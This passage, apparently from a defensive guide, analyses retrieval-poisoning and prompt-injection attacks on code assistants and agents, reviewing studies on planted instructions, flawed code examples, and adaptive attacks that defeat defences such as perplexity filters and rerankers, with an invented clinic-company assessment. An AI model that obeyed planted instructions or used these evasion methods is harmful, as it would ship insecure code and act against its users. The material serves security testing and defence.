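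A vendor can also give the reranker more candidates without lengthening the prompt. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of this with five poisoned documents and five places in the final prompt. As the candidate pool grew from 40 to 100, the attack's success rate gradually fell, but it was still 72.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents to answer. The attack was designed to get its documents past both the retriever and the reranker, so a larger pool mostly added legitimate documents to compete with them. A larger pool would instead help a planted document that the retriever ranks 60th, because a pool of 40 would exclude it.

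### Whether honest items dilute a planted one

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) kept one poisoned passage in the prompt and added clean ones around it. The poisoned passage, at most 100 words long, names the correct answer to a question, denies it and gives a false one. The attack succeeds if the false answer appears in the model's output.

| Passages in the prompt | Poisoned share | Success, Mistral-7B | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
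|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 93% | 83% |

Nineteen unpoisoned passages made almost no difference to the attack's success, and neither did the poisoned passage's position. When the researchers moved it through all five places of a five-passage prompt, success stayed between 93% and 95% for Mistral and between 89% and 93% for Llama. The table's rates for five passages, 89% and 88%, should fall within these ranges, but each is below its model's range. Differences of about five points are therefore probably noise, and Llama's decline to 83% may be too.

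The result may not extend to other planted text or other models. This passage includes an argument against the correct answer, which other planted text may lack. The two models were also highly vulnerable to the attack. On the same questions, it succeeded less often against GPT-5.2 (69%) and DeepSeek-V4 (60%). Honest passages might have more effect on a model that favors the false answer less strongly, but Zhurekbay and colleagues did not vary k for those two.

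Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, found a clearer decline. They planted five passages and varied k from 1 to 10 on three small models. On MS MARCO, the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10, when the planted passages could fill at most half the places. Each rate is based on 100 questions, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues chose this result to illustrate dilution, though, and they conclude that the attack remains effective over a range of k.

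Their attacker also alters the user's query, which an outsider who only plants a file can't do. The attacker adds an instruction and a question that the planted passages match, which helps bring the passages into the prompt and tells the model which question to answer. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary planted text would reach the prompt as k grows.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues held k at 5 and varied the number of planted passages. On MS MARCO, success rose from about 30% with one passage to more than 90% with five. They attribute the low rate to poor retrieval, because the retrieval score (F1) was below 30%. But F1 combines the share of places that are poisoned with the share of planted passages that arrive, and with one planted passage and five places it cannot exceed

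2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

A score just under 30% would mean that the passage was present in almost nine cases out of ten. If so, it usually reached the prompt but did not influence the model as intended, even though it filled a fifth of the places. Zhurekbay and colleagues' passage succeeded with a twentieth of the places, so a passage's content may matter more than its share.

Other evidence is weaker. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that the effect of increasing k on success varied by attack, but each data point comes from a single run, and some prompts may have been cut off at large k. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) argues that extra unpoisoned documents may dilute or override a fixed number of poisoned ones, but does not measure this effect.

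Planted instructions are harder to dilute with honest content than false claims are. Chang and colleagues found that nearly all of the 11 models they tested followed a planted instruction to answer "Yes" once it was among the top five results. Honest passages can contradict a false answer but not an instruction. A flawed code example falls between the two. A secure function next to it gives the model an alternative to copy but doesn't show that the flawed one is dangerous.

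The success rates in Ye and colleagues' test can't safely be used to show how k affects success on code. The paper labels them as GPT-4o-mini's, but at k = 10 they match the main results for DeepSeek-V3 for 11 of the 12 malicious names. For matplotlib, for example, the rate is 27.4%, which is DeepSeek-V3's main result, while GPT-4o-mini's was 67.7%. If the k = 5 and k = 20 rates do come from GPT-4o-mini, the table compares two models as well as three values of k. That could explain why success is lower at k = 10 than at both k = 5 and k = 20 for seven of the names. For code, then, the paper has usable figures for how k affects the poisoned share, but its effect on success has to be inferred from question answering.

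### Position and length in code

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions in long documents, including code reviews, where the model decides whether to approve a proposed change. The planted text claims to come from someone with authority, such as a senior engineer, and tells the model to approve. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B approved 13% of the changes. It approved 53% when the planted text was on the first line, 85% when it was in the middle and 87% when it was on the last line. With 100 reviews, the gap between the first line and the other two positions is too large to be chance.

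An instruction's position in a file hardly mattered for a coding agent. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same instructions at the start, middle or end of files that an agent reads during programming tasks. In runs where the agent read the instruction, an agent using GPT-5.4 carried it out 12.6% of the time when it was at the start of a file, 11.1% in the middle and 13.0% at the end. The contrast with code review is probably due to the different set-ups. In a code review, the model reads one long text and then answers, so the last line may be close to the end of the prompt. An agent may open several more files after the planted one, so the end of that file is usually somewhere in the middle of what it has read.

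The kind of file made a much bigger difference. One instruction told the agent to write a database query open to SQL injection. GPT-5.4 followed it in 79% of cases when it was in the README, 59% in a to-do file, 28% in a data file and 11% in a code file. Filling a larger context window with both documentation and code may therefore add more risk than filling it with code alone.

Guo and colleagues also compared tasks of different lengths. Agents carried out 23.8% of the instructions they read during single tasks, 12.2% when the researchers combined two or three tasks, and 10.7% with four or five. The drop is consistent with dilution, but the mix of files could explain part of it. Every project had one README and one to-do file, while the number of code and data files grew with each added task. If a short task had one code file and one data file, and a long one had four of each, GPT-5.4's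 average rate for each kind of file would imply a fall in the overall rate from about 15% to 11% even if length had no effect. Individual file length was only weakly linked to success, and the link could be chance in a sample of 15 files.

To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues gave a model shorter and longer portions of the same research paper, with a planted message asking for a high score. The table shows how often the message worked with no defence and with each of two defences that do well on short texts. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama trained to resist planted instructions, and PromptLocate tries to find and delete them.

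| Text given to the model | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The figures in the last row are the same as the study's averages across all four of its tasks, so they probably don't describe paper reviews alone. Elsewhere, the study reports attack success rates on full papers of 100% with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with MetaSecAlign, which would make the effect of length even larger. With either set of figures, the extra legitimate text weakened both defences and did not make the undefended attack less successful. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text may obscure whatever signal a defence relies on, but they did not test this.

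Longer prompts can also cause a detector to raise more false alarms. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* reports that its detector's false-positive rate rose from 13% to 58% when the number of retrieved documents increased from five to ten.

The choice of model can matter more than position or length. Across all the files in the coding tests, attacks succeeded 67.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.6% against GPT-5.6, and 0.0% against Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. But in Liu and colleagues' tests with long documents, GPT-5.6 gave the verdict the attacker wanted in 61% of cases on average, compared with 8% without an attack. The attackers' goals probably explain much of this difference. Guo and colleagues mostly used instructions to do something plainly harmful, such as deleting a system file, while Liu and colleagues sought a favourable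 verdict, which the model might have given anyway. A model that refuses plainly harmful instructions may still be swayed towards a favourable verdict.

The near-zero rates were also measured with one fixed wording of the planted text. In a separate test on office and travel tasks, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write that text. The model's versions succeeded in 33.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, while three standard wordings never succeeded.

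### When the whole repository fits

If an assistant reads the entire repository for every request, all the repository's code moves from "competes" to "always loaded" in the inventory. That includes files nobody would search for, such as old test data, abandoned documentation and code copied from other projects.

Loading everything helps planted instructions more than planted code. In the clinic company's selection test, the planted calendar function reached the prompt for ten of 100 requests and the off-topic note for none. If the collection had been small enough to load in full, both would have been present all 100 times. But the 90 additional requests mostly have nothing to do with calendars, so the model has little reason to copy the calendar function for them. An instruction can work even when the request is unrelated to it. Without tuning, an off-topic instruction normally ranks too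 low to be selected, and loading everything would remove that obstacle without any effort by the attacker.

It is unknown how often such an instruction would work. A 400-token note is 5% of an 8,000-token prompt but 0.04% of a million-token one. The documents in LongPIBench run to tens of thousands of tokens at most, and the question-answering tests used far shorter prompts. An assessor whose product loads whole repositories would have to measure the success rate directly.

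### Why most products still select

Caching makes price less of an obstacle to sending a whole project with each request. Suppose the clinic company's main project came to 600,000 tokens, and its 60 programmers each made 20 requests a day. At $8 per million tokens, sending the whole project each time would cost $4.80 per request, or $5,760 a day. At the cached price of $0.20 per million, it would cost $0.12 per request, or $144 a day, plus the cost of sending the text again whenever the cached copy expires or the project changes. A company might well pay that for a small repository, but a repository with a billion tokens doesn't fit in the context window at any price.

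Delay is harder to avoid. Hartman writes that Sourcegraph set both a token budget and a time limit for fetching context because a long prompt slows the answer.

There is also some evidence that completion tools don't need more text. The entry by Yusuf and colleagues in the JetBrains competition did best on Python with five chunks. When they also cut the code around the gap down to the nearest enclosing function or class, the score barely changed for Python (from 0.66 to 0.65) and rose slightly for Kotlin (from 0.67 to 0.69). These were small models with short windows, so a current model might make better use of extra text.

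A larger window mainly lets agents open more files before the product has to summarise the conversation, and each file may contain planted text. If every file an agent opens has an independent 3% chance of being poisoned, the chance of reading at least one poisoned file is 14% after five files, 46% after 20 and 95% after 100. The longer task may make each planted instruction less effective. But even if the whole drop from 23.8% to 10.7% in Guo and colleagues' tests came from length, the attacker would still gain by the rule above, because the chance of reading a poisoned file more than triples between five files and 20.

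Real agents don't choose files at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of its runs, but opened the README and the to-do file in fewer than 5%, even though the task told agents to look at any documentation they came across. When it did read those two documents, instructions planted in them often worked, so its main protection was that it rarely opened them. Selection still keeps planted text away from some agents, but this depends on which files the model tends to open, and that can change when the vendor updates the model.

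### Comparing two budgets on the same assistant

An assessor can find the net effect by running the same requests at both settings. *MINE* (2026) describes a benchmark with this kind of design, in which each of 694 short texts has a longer version of about 4,000 words that keeps the sentence containing the answer. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of length without mixing in differences between questions. For a code assistant, the comparison could go as follows:

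1. Run the selection test at the old and the new budget with the same planted items, and record how often each item is present, its share of the tokens and its position.
2. Run the influence test at both budgets, using requests for which the item is present at both.
3. Repeat the influence test at the new budget with the extra space filled by unrelated code, and compare the results. This shows whether relevant honest code protects the model or whether length alone explains the change.
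4. Repeat the whole comparison with a harmless planted instruction, because instructions and examples may respond differently.

Suppose the clinic company raises its search tool's budget from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In these invented results, the calendar function's selection rate for calendar requests rises from 75% to 90%, and the extra flawed outputs it causes when present fall from 30 to 27 per 100. The overall effect goes from 22.5 (0.75 × 30) to 24.3 (0.90 × 27) extra flawed outputs per 100 calendar requests, which is practically no change.

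The off-topic note never reached the prompt before, but at the new budget it does for 12 of the 100 test requests. The company had skipped influence tests for off-topic instructions in this source because none reached the prompt, and it now has to run them.

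## Choosing defences and checking that they work

The clinic company could keep the off-topic note out of the knowledge base, rank it lower, or limit what the model can do after reading it. Each option lowers a different factor in the attacker's chance of success. In the earlier invented example, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, halving one factor cuts the overall rate from 6% to 3%, and halving two cuts it to 1.5%. These figures hold only if the attacker leaves the text unchanged. An attacker who learns about a defence will usually rewrite the text, and many defences that stop the original fail against the rewritten version.

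### Keeping poisoned items out

A source allowlist restricts the assistant to sources the company has approved. It works best for blocking sources that nobody needs. The clinic company could stop its agents from opening arbitrary web pages and lose little, but its programmers need customer tickets. An allowlist doesn't help when outsiders can write to an approved source, as they could through the custom instructions in Context7.

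Documentation needs the same review as code if an assistant reads it. For the clinic company, that means a second person approves every change to an instruction file or to any file it imports, including the setup guide that three contract writers can currently change without approval. Reviewers need an editor that shows invisible characters, because the TrapDoor attackers used them to hide instructions. Reviewing every edit takes time and would probably still miss a change like the renamed setting in the Copilot demonstration.

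Pinning keeps a package, dataset or set of documents at an exact version, so new text arrives only when someone updates it. The delay helps only if somebody finds the poison before the update. The campaign behind the malicious package in the Downloads case went unnoticed for about two years, so waiting a month before each update would have made little difference. Pinning also delays security fixes and preserves any poisoned item already in the pinned version.

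Most attack experiments start with the poisoned item already in the collection, so they don't give success rates for these three measures. A company can find its own rates by submitting harmless test changes and counting how many pass review.

### Making planted text harder to select

A per-source limit caps how many places in the prompt one source can fill. The documentation that promoted malicious Python packages took up to 7.4 of ten places on average. A cap of two would have reduced that to two at most if all the documents came from one source, but an attacker with several accounts could get around it. A single item may also be enough for an attack to succeed. In the question-answering tests, one false passage worked about as well among 19 genuine ones as it did alone.

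Trust-weighted ranking lowers the scores of items from less trusted sources. In the earlier date-parsing example, a planted item had to beat 0.72 and scored 0.74. If the assistant subtracts 0.05 from anything that no employee has reviewed, the item falls to 0.69 and stays out. The attacker now needs a raw score above 0.77, which a tuned prefix might achieve. The penalty also removes useful outside documentation that scores between 0.72 and 0.77, so the company should check how much of that its programmers rely on.

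Retrieval that combines word overlap with embeddings can stop text that an attacker has tuned only for the embedding model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combining vector search with BM25, which scores word overlap, blocked every attack that used the embedding model's internals to tune a pair of documents. But *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that planted text containing the words of the request also shifted BM25 rankings, and that added text could shift hybrid ones. These results are compatible because text tuned for vectors may share few words with the request, while text that copies the request scores well on both measures. An attacker therefore has to use relevant words against a hybrid retriever, but these are easy to guess in programming.

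The CodePoisonRAG test showed that ordinary rerankers don't keep out relevant planted code either. *ProGRank* (2026) proposes a reranking method designed to resist poisoning. The method uses signals from the retriever and needs no extra model. The paper also cites benchmarks in which poisoning that adapts to the defence weakened many existing methods.

Chang and colleagues tested three simple defences against their tuned prefixes:

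| Defence | Result against the original attack | What the attacker changed | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request before the search | Over 90% still selected in most collections, but about 44% in TREC-COVID | Tuned the prefix on several rewordings | As effective as with no defence, or more so |
| Rejecting text with high perplexity | Average perplexity of 154.1 for planted text and 46.6 for honest text | Repeated the planted text once | Average perplexity of 14.4 for planted text |
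| Masking ten random tokens | 100% still selected | Nothing | Not needed |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A value of 47 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The filter is meant to catch tuned prefixes because they are hard to predict, but repeating the planted text once made it easier to predict than honest text. A filter could also reject very low values, although the researchers did not test this. In a code collection, that might exclude licence notices and automatically generated files, which are also repetitive.

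Masking did reduce selection when the researchers removed exactly the tokens the attack had added, but a defender wouldn't know which ones those were. Many were ordinary words, and the most common in the finance collection was "business".

None of these three defences is likely to stop an attacker's code that is relevant to the request. When Gadey and colleagues reworded their 85 requests, the attack on Code Llama succeeded 78 times, compared with 79 with the original wording.

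### Making the model less likely to follow or copy planted text

Marking outside text and training models to ignore instructions in it can stop some planted instructions, but MetaSecAlign's results on long documents showed that such training can fall far short. Neither measure leads a model to reject a flawed example.

A stronger form of separation would process material from each source independently. Štorek and colleagues consider this promising but argue that researchers would first have to understand much better how each piece of context affects a model's output. They also discuss replacing descriptive names in code with neutral ones before the model reads it. This should remove the effect of a malicious renaming, but models rely on names to understand code, so their answers could get much worse. Štorek and colleagues did not test either idea.

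Security guidance is a more direct answer to flawed examples. CodeGuarder, a defence for assistants that retrieve code, looks up advice on the weaknesses relevant to a request and adds it to the prompt. Gadey and colleagues repeated their attack with CodeGuarder switched on:

| Model | Successful attacks without CodeGuarder | Successful attacks with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (0.93) | 60 of 85 (0.71) |
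| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 51 of 85 (0.60) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) |

Selection hardly changed, since 84 of the 85 flawed functions still reached Code Llama's prompt. The benefit varied by weakness. On Qwen, successful SQL injections fell from seven to two out of ten, but attempts to make the models run user input as code still succeeded eight or nine times out of ten on all three models. Gadey and colleagues suggest that a model may mention the danger or add a superficial check but still copy the flaw.

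The measured benefit also depends on the judge. A second language model found the chosen weakness in 61% of Qwen's defended outputs, compared with 40% for the first judge. No run combined the guidance with secure examples, so it is unclear how many of the remaining flaws the models would have written anyway.

The defence raised the average number of tokens from 1,238 to 2,236 and the average response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. A programmer might accept that delay when generating a whole function but not while typing a line. The company also has to protect the collection of security advice, since anyone who can edit it can insert text into the prompt.

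Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the attack so that it learns to resist them. Štorek and colleagues tried it on three small models that classify C functions as vulnerable or safe. They used their renaming search to make misleading versions of the training functions, trained the models on these and the original data together, and then attacked the models again.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
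|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| CodeT5+ 110M | 97.8% | 87.4% |

The training helped only CodeT5+, for which the attack also needed about 2.5 times as many queries. The increases for the other two may be due to chance. These classifiers were right only about 62% of the time before any attack, and they don't write code, so the result is weak evidence about a modern assistant. But it does show that adding examples of an attack to the training data doesn't guarantee resistance to it.

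### Checking what the assistant produces

A package check compares every package the assistant tries to import or install with the company's approved list. It should run in the package manager or a company registry, where text in the prompt can't make the model skip it. Such a check would have blocked the malicious packages in the documentation attack, because their names all differed from those of the real packages. It would miss a malicious new version of an approved package. The researchers behind that attack also warn that strict lists could entrench packages that are already dominant.

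They also tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could detect their attack from the retrieved documents, the complete prompt or the finished answer. Checking the complete prompt worked to some extent but required a lot of resources for every request, while checking the answer required fewer resources but was less accurate. The detection rate was low for documents, which the researchers attributed partly to some documents not being poisoned. If they counted a correct verdict of "clean" as a miss, that rate understates how well the detector works. They did not account for false alarms, so the test can't show whether the detector would be usable in daily work.

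Static analysis examines code without running it. It can find known dangerous patterns, but it does little to catch a malicious import, which looks like any other import. In the same study, the scanner Bandit found an average of 0.10 security problems per answer when the matplotlib documentation was poisoned and 0.13 when it was clean.

A missing check is harder to find than a dangerous operation because the code contains no pattern for a tool to match. In one of Štorek and colleagues' cases, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that puts a user's text into the header of a web response. Its original version rejected text containing line breaks, which an attacker could use to forge part of the response. After the researchers renamed a function elsewhere in the prompt, the new version left out this check but otherwise worked. To flag the omission, a tool would have to determine that the text comes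 from a user and that this function is responsible for rejecting line breaks.

Recognising that a check is missing often requires knowing what the application is for. A function that returns appointments without checking who is asking is a serious flaw in the clinic company's patient portal but correct in a public timetable that contains no names. Scanners that try to guess which checks an application needs produce many false alarms, and those that must respond while a programmer types have time for only simple pattern matching. GitHub added a filter for vulnerable code to Copilot in 2023, but the renamed setting still led Copilot to write an SQL injection.

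Ordinary tests can miss problems too. In the bug experiments on HumanEval+, for nearly half of the tasks, at least one of the eight models wrote faulty code that passed more than 90% of the tests. A company can do better by writing its security rules as tests. For example, a test could log in as one patient, request another patient's appointments and check that the request is refused. It would fail whenever the access check is missing, however the rest of the code looks. But such tests cover only the rules that someone has thought to write down.

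People can't practically review the context for most requests. The clinic company's 60 programmers make 1,200 requests a day, so at five minutes each, reading the context would take 100 hours a day. Reviewing the resulting code is more realistic, especially where it handles logins, payments or patient records. Before reading the code, reviewers should ask which checks it needs, because a function that looks complete gives them no reason to look for missing ones.

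### Limiting what an agent can do

Permissions matter most when the attacker wants the agent to take actions, not just write flawed code. An agent without network access can't send a login key to a stranger, whatever it has read. The company can run agents in an isolated environment without real credentials, prevent them from changing their own settings, and require approval before they install anything. Each restriction makes some legitimate work slower or impossible, and programmers who see too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading.

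Checks outside the model have worked better than defences that rely on the model in at least one direct comparison. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter's task was much easier than finding a flaw in new code, because the developers knew exactly which secrets it had to look for.

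Systems such as Progent and CaMeL check an agent's actions against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such systems against an attacker who knows the policy and optimises the attack to get past it. The paper describes it as an open question whether they would withstand a strong attack of this kind. The proposed test also measures how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much delay the checks add. Even a perfect policy on an agent's actions can't stop a programmer from accepting a function that lacks a security check.

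### Tracing a bad output to its source

If a poisoned item gets through, investigators need to know what was in the prompt. A useful log records the text of each item in the prompt or an exact reference to it, the item's source and version, the model version, the output and any actions taken. Once investigators find a poisoned item, they can search the log for every other request that included it and check the code written from those requests.

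Štorek and colleagues regard the storage and computing costs of such logs as prohibitive. That may be true for a vendor with millions of users, but storage is cheap for a single company. At 8,000 tokens per prompt and four bytes per token, the clinic company's 1,200 daily requests take about 38 MB. Million-token prompts would take up to 4.8 GB a day, which is still manageable. Privacy may be a bigger problem, because the logs could contain patient data. The researchers also point out that the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the investigation, so nobody can reproduce the output.

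The log shows everything the model read, but not which item caused the problem. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention weights to narrow this down. When a model writes a token, these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. The method takes the logged context and the bad output, and works as follows:

1. Split the context into segments, for example of 100 words each.
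2. Choose 40% of the segments at random and run them through an open model with the request and the bad output.
3. In each chosen segment, find the five tokens that receive the most attention from the output, and average their weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times with different random choices, and average the scores for each segment.
5. Report the highest-scoring segments, normally five.

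Step 3 uses only five tokens because attention tends to concentrate on a few, such as full stops, and the rest are mostly noise. The random choice in step 2 deals with repeated attacks. Attention weights add up to 1, so if ten tokens draw equal attention, each can receive at most a tenth. Leaving out some copies of the attack makes the remaining ones stand out.

The table compares AttnTrace with TracLLM, an earlier method that removes parts of the context and measures how the model's output probabilities change. Precision is the share of reported segments that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious segments that the method reports.

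| Planted material and dataset | AttnTrace: precision / recall | AttnTrace: time | TracLLM: precision / recall | TracLLM: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, MuSiQue | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 s | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 s |
| Instructions, NarrativeQA | 0.96 / 0.85 | 44.0 s | 0.96 / 0.84 | 644.7 s |
| False passages, HotpotQA | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 s | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 s |
| False passages, MS MARCO | 0.89 / 0.89 | 5.8 s | 0.78 / 0.79 | 96.4 s |

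The gain in accuracy is small for instructions and larger for false passages, but AttnTrace is much faster in every case. The test design limits its recall for instructions. The researchers inserted each instruction five times and counted a copy that crossed a segment boundary as two malicious segments, so five reported segments couldn't always cover them all.

AttnTrace also works when the investigator has no access to the original model's attention weights. It used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to analyse outputs from GPT-5. Removing the five segments AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%.

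AttnTrace was also tested against malicious text tuned to receive little attention while still producing the attacker's answer. It found the text in every successful attack. Splitting an instruction into four pieces made it harder to find. When AttnTrace reported five segments, recall was between 77% and 87%. With ten, recall rose to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the reported segments were innocent.

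The experiments used questions, stories and meeting transcripts. In code, high attention is weaker evidence of an attack, since a model should attend to relevant examples. The method also reports its top five segments whether or not any are malicious. An investigator should start with these segments, removing each one from the prompt to see whether the bad output disappears.

AttnTrace can also help a detector by reducing how much text it has to check. DataSentinel, a detector of planted instructions, raised a false alarm on every clean long context. When it checked only the three segments that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, though it missed up to 21% of the successful attacks. At 1,200 requests a day, the clinic company would still get about 72 false alarms a day. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an attack, it would get a real alarm about once every ten days.

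### Testing a defence through the real write routes

A defence test should start where an attacker would, so that the planted text has to pass the review, ranking and any filters along the way. The assessor can choose a route from the inventory of sources: submitting a customer ticket through the web form, sending an error report using the public key, or changing the setup guide from a contract writer's account. For outside services, the assessor should use a private test library or get the operator's permission.

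1. Prepare two harmless items for each route. One asks the assistant to add a particular comment to its code. The other is a correct, relevant function with an unusual but harmless feature that is easy to recognise in the output.
2. Submit the items through the real route, and record whether each passes review and enters the knowledge base.
3. Send ordinary requests with the defence off and then on, keeping the model and all other settings the same.
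4. For each request, record separately whether the item reached the prompt, whether it changed the output and whether a later check caught the change.
5. Give a tester a full description of the defence and let them revise the items. Record the number of attempts.
6. Run a set of normal tasks with no planted items, and measure correct results, delay, token use, approval requests and false alarms.
7. Remove the items, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, the index or the agent's tools.

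Step 5 can change the result completely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It criticises the common practice of testing new defences on a fixed list of old attacks, and recommends using human attackers as well as automated ones.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to organise the work that takes fewer resources. The first stage uses an existing attack, and the second uses different templates to get past defences that detect familiar wording. If both fail, a language model given information about the defence revises the attack text over ten rounds. One defence in the study, the Sanitizer, failed at a notable rate only in this last stage.

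An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. An assessor should therefore report the number of attempts allowed alongside the success rate.

Trying many versions can also exaggerate the attacker's success. Suppose a tester tries 50 versions of an item ten times each, and every version really works 10% of the time. There is a nearly even chance that at least one succeeds four times or more. The tester should run the best version again on new requests and report that result.

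These invented results are for a defence the clinic company is considering for its search tool. Each attack row covers 100 different requests about calendars, and the last column comes from 100 normal tasks with no planted items.

| Setting | Item in the prompt | Item changed the output | Normal tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75 | 30 | 82 |
| Defence, original item | 20 | 0 | 79 |
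| Defence, item revised by a tester who knows it | 60 | 12 | 79 |

The third row shows that the defence cuts the attack's success rate from 30% to 12%, mostly by reducing the item's influence on the output. Without the defence, the item changed the output in 40% of the cases where it arrived (30 of 75), compared with 20% with the defence (12 of 60). Someone who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that the defence had solved the problem. The difference between 82 and 79 correct tasks could easily be chance, so the company would need to test more tasks to find out whether the defence makes the assistant less useful.

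### What zero successes can prove

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, p is 0.0295, or about 3%. A quick approximation is 3/n. The zero in the second row is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3%. At that rate, 50 relevant requests would have a 78% chance of producing at least one affected output. To show that the rate is below 1%, the assessor needs 299 trials without a success.

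The bound on influence is much weaker in this example because the item reached the prompt only 20 times. No successes in 20 trials is compatible with an influence rate of up to 14%. If a later update to the search tool brings the item into the prompt every time, the overall rate could rise to 14% without any change in the model.

Repeated runs don't count as independent trials if they tend to give the same answer. Suppose the assessor runs ten requests ten times each and no attack succeeds. If all ten runs of each request gave the same result, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Running 100 different requests once each gives a much tighter bound with the same number of runs.

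The formula also holds only if the attacker keeps using the same text. A tester's 100 failed attempts with one text do not limit how often an untested text could succeed.
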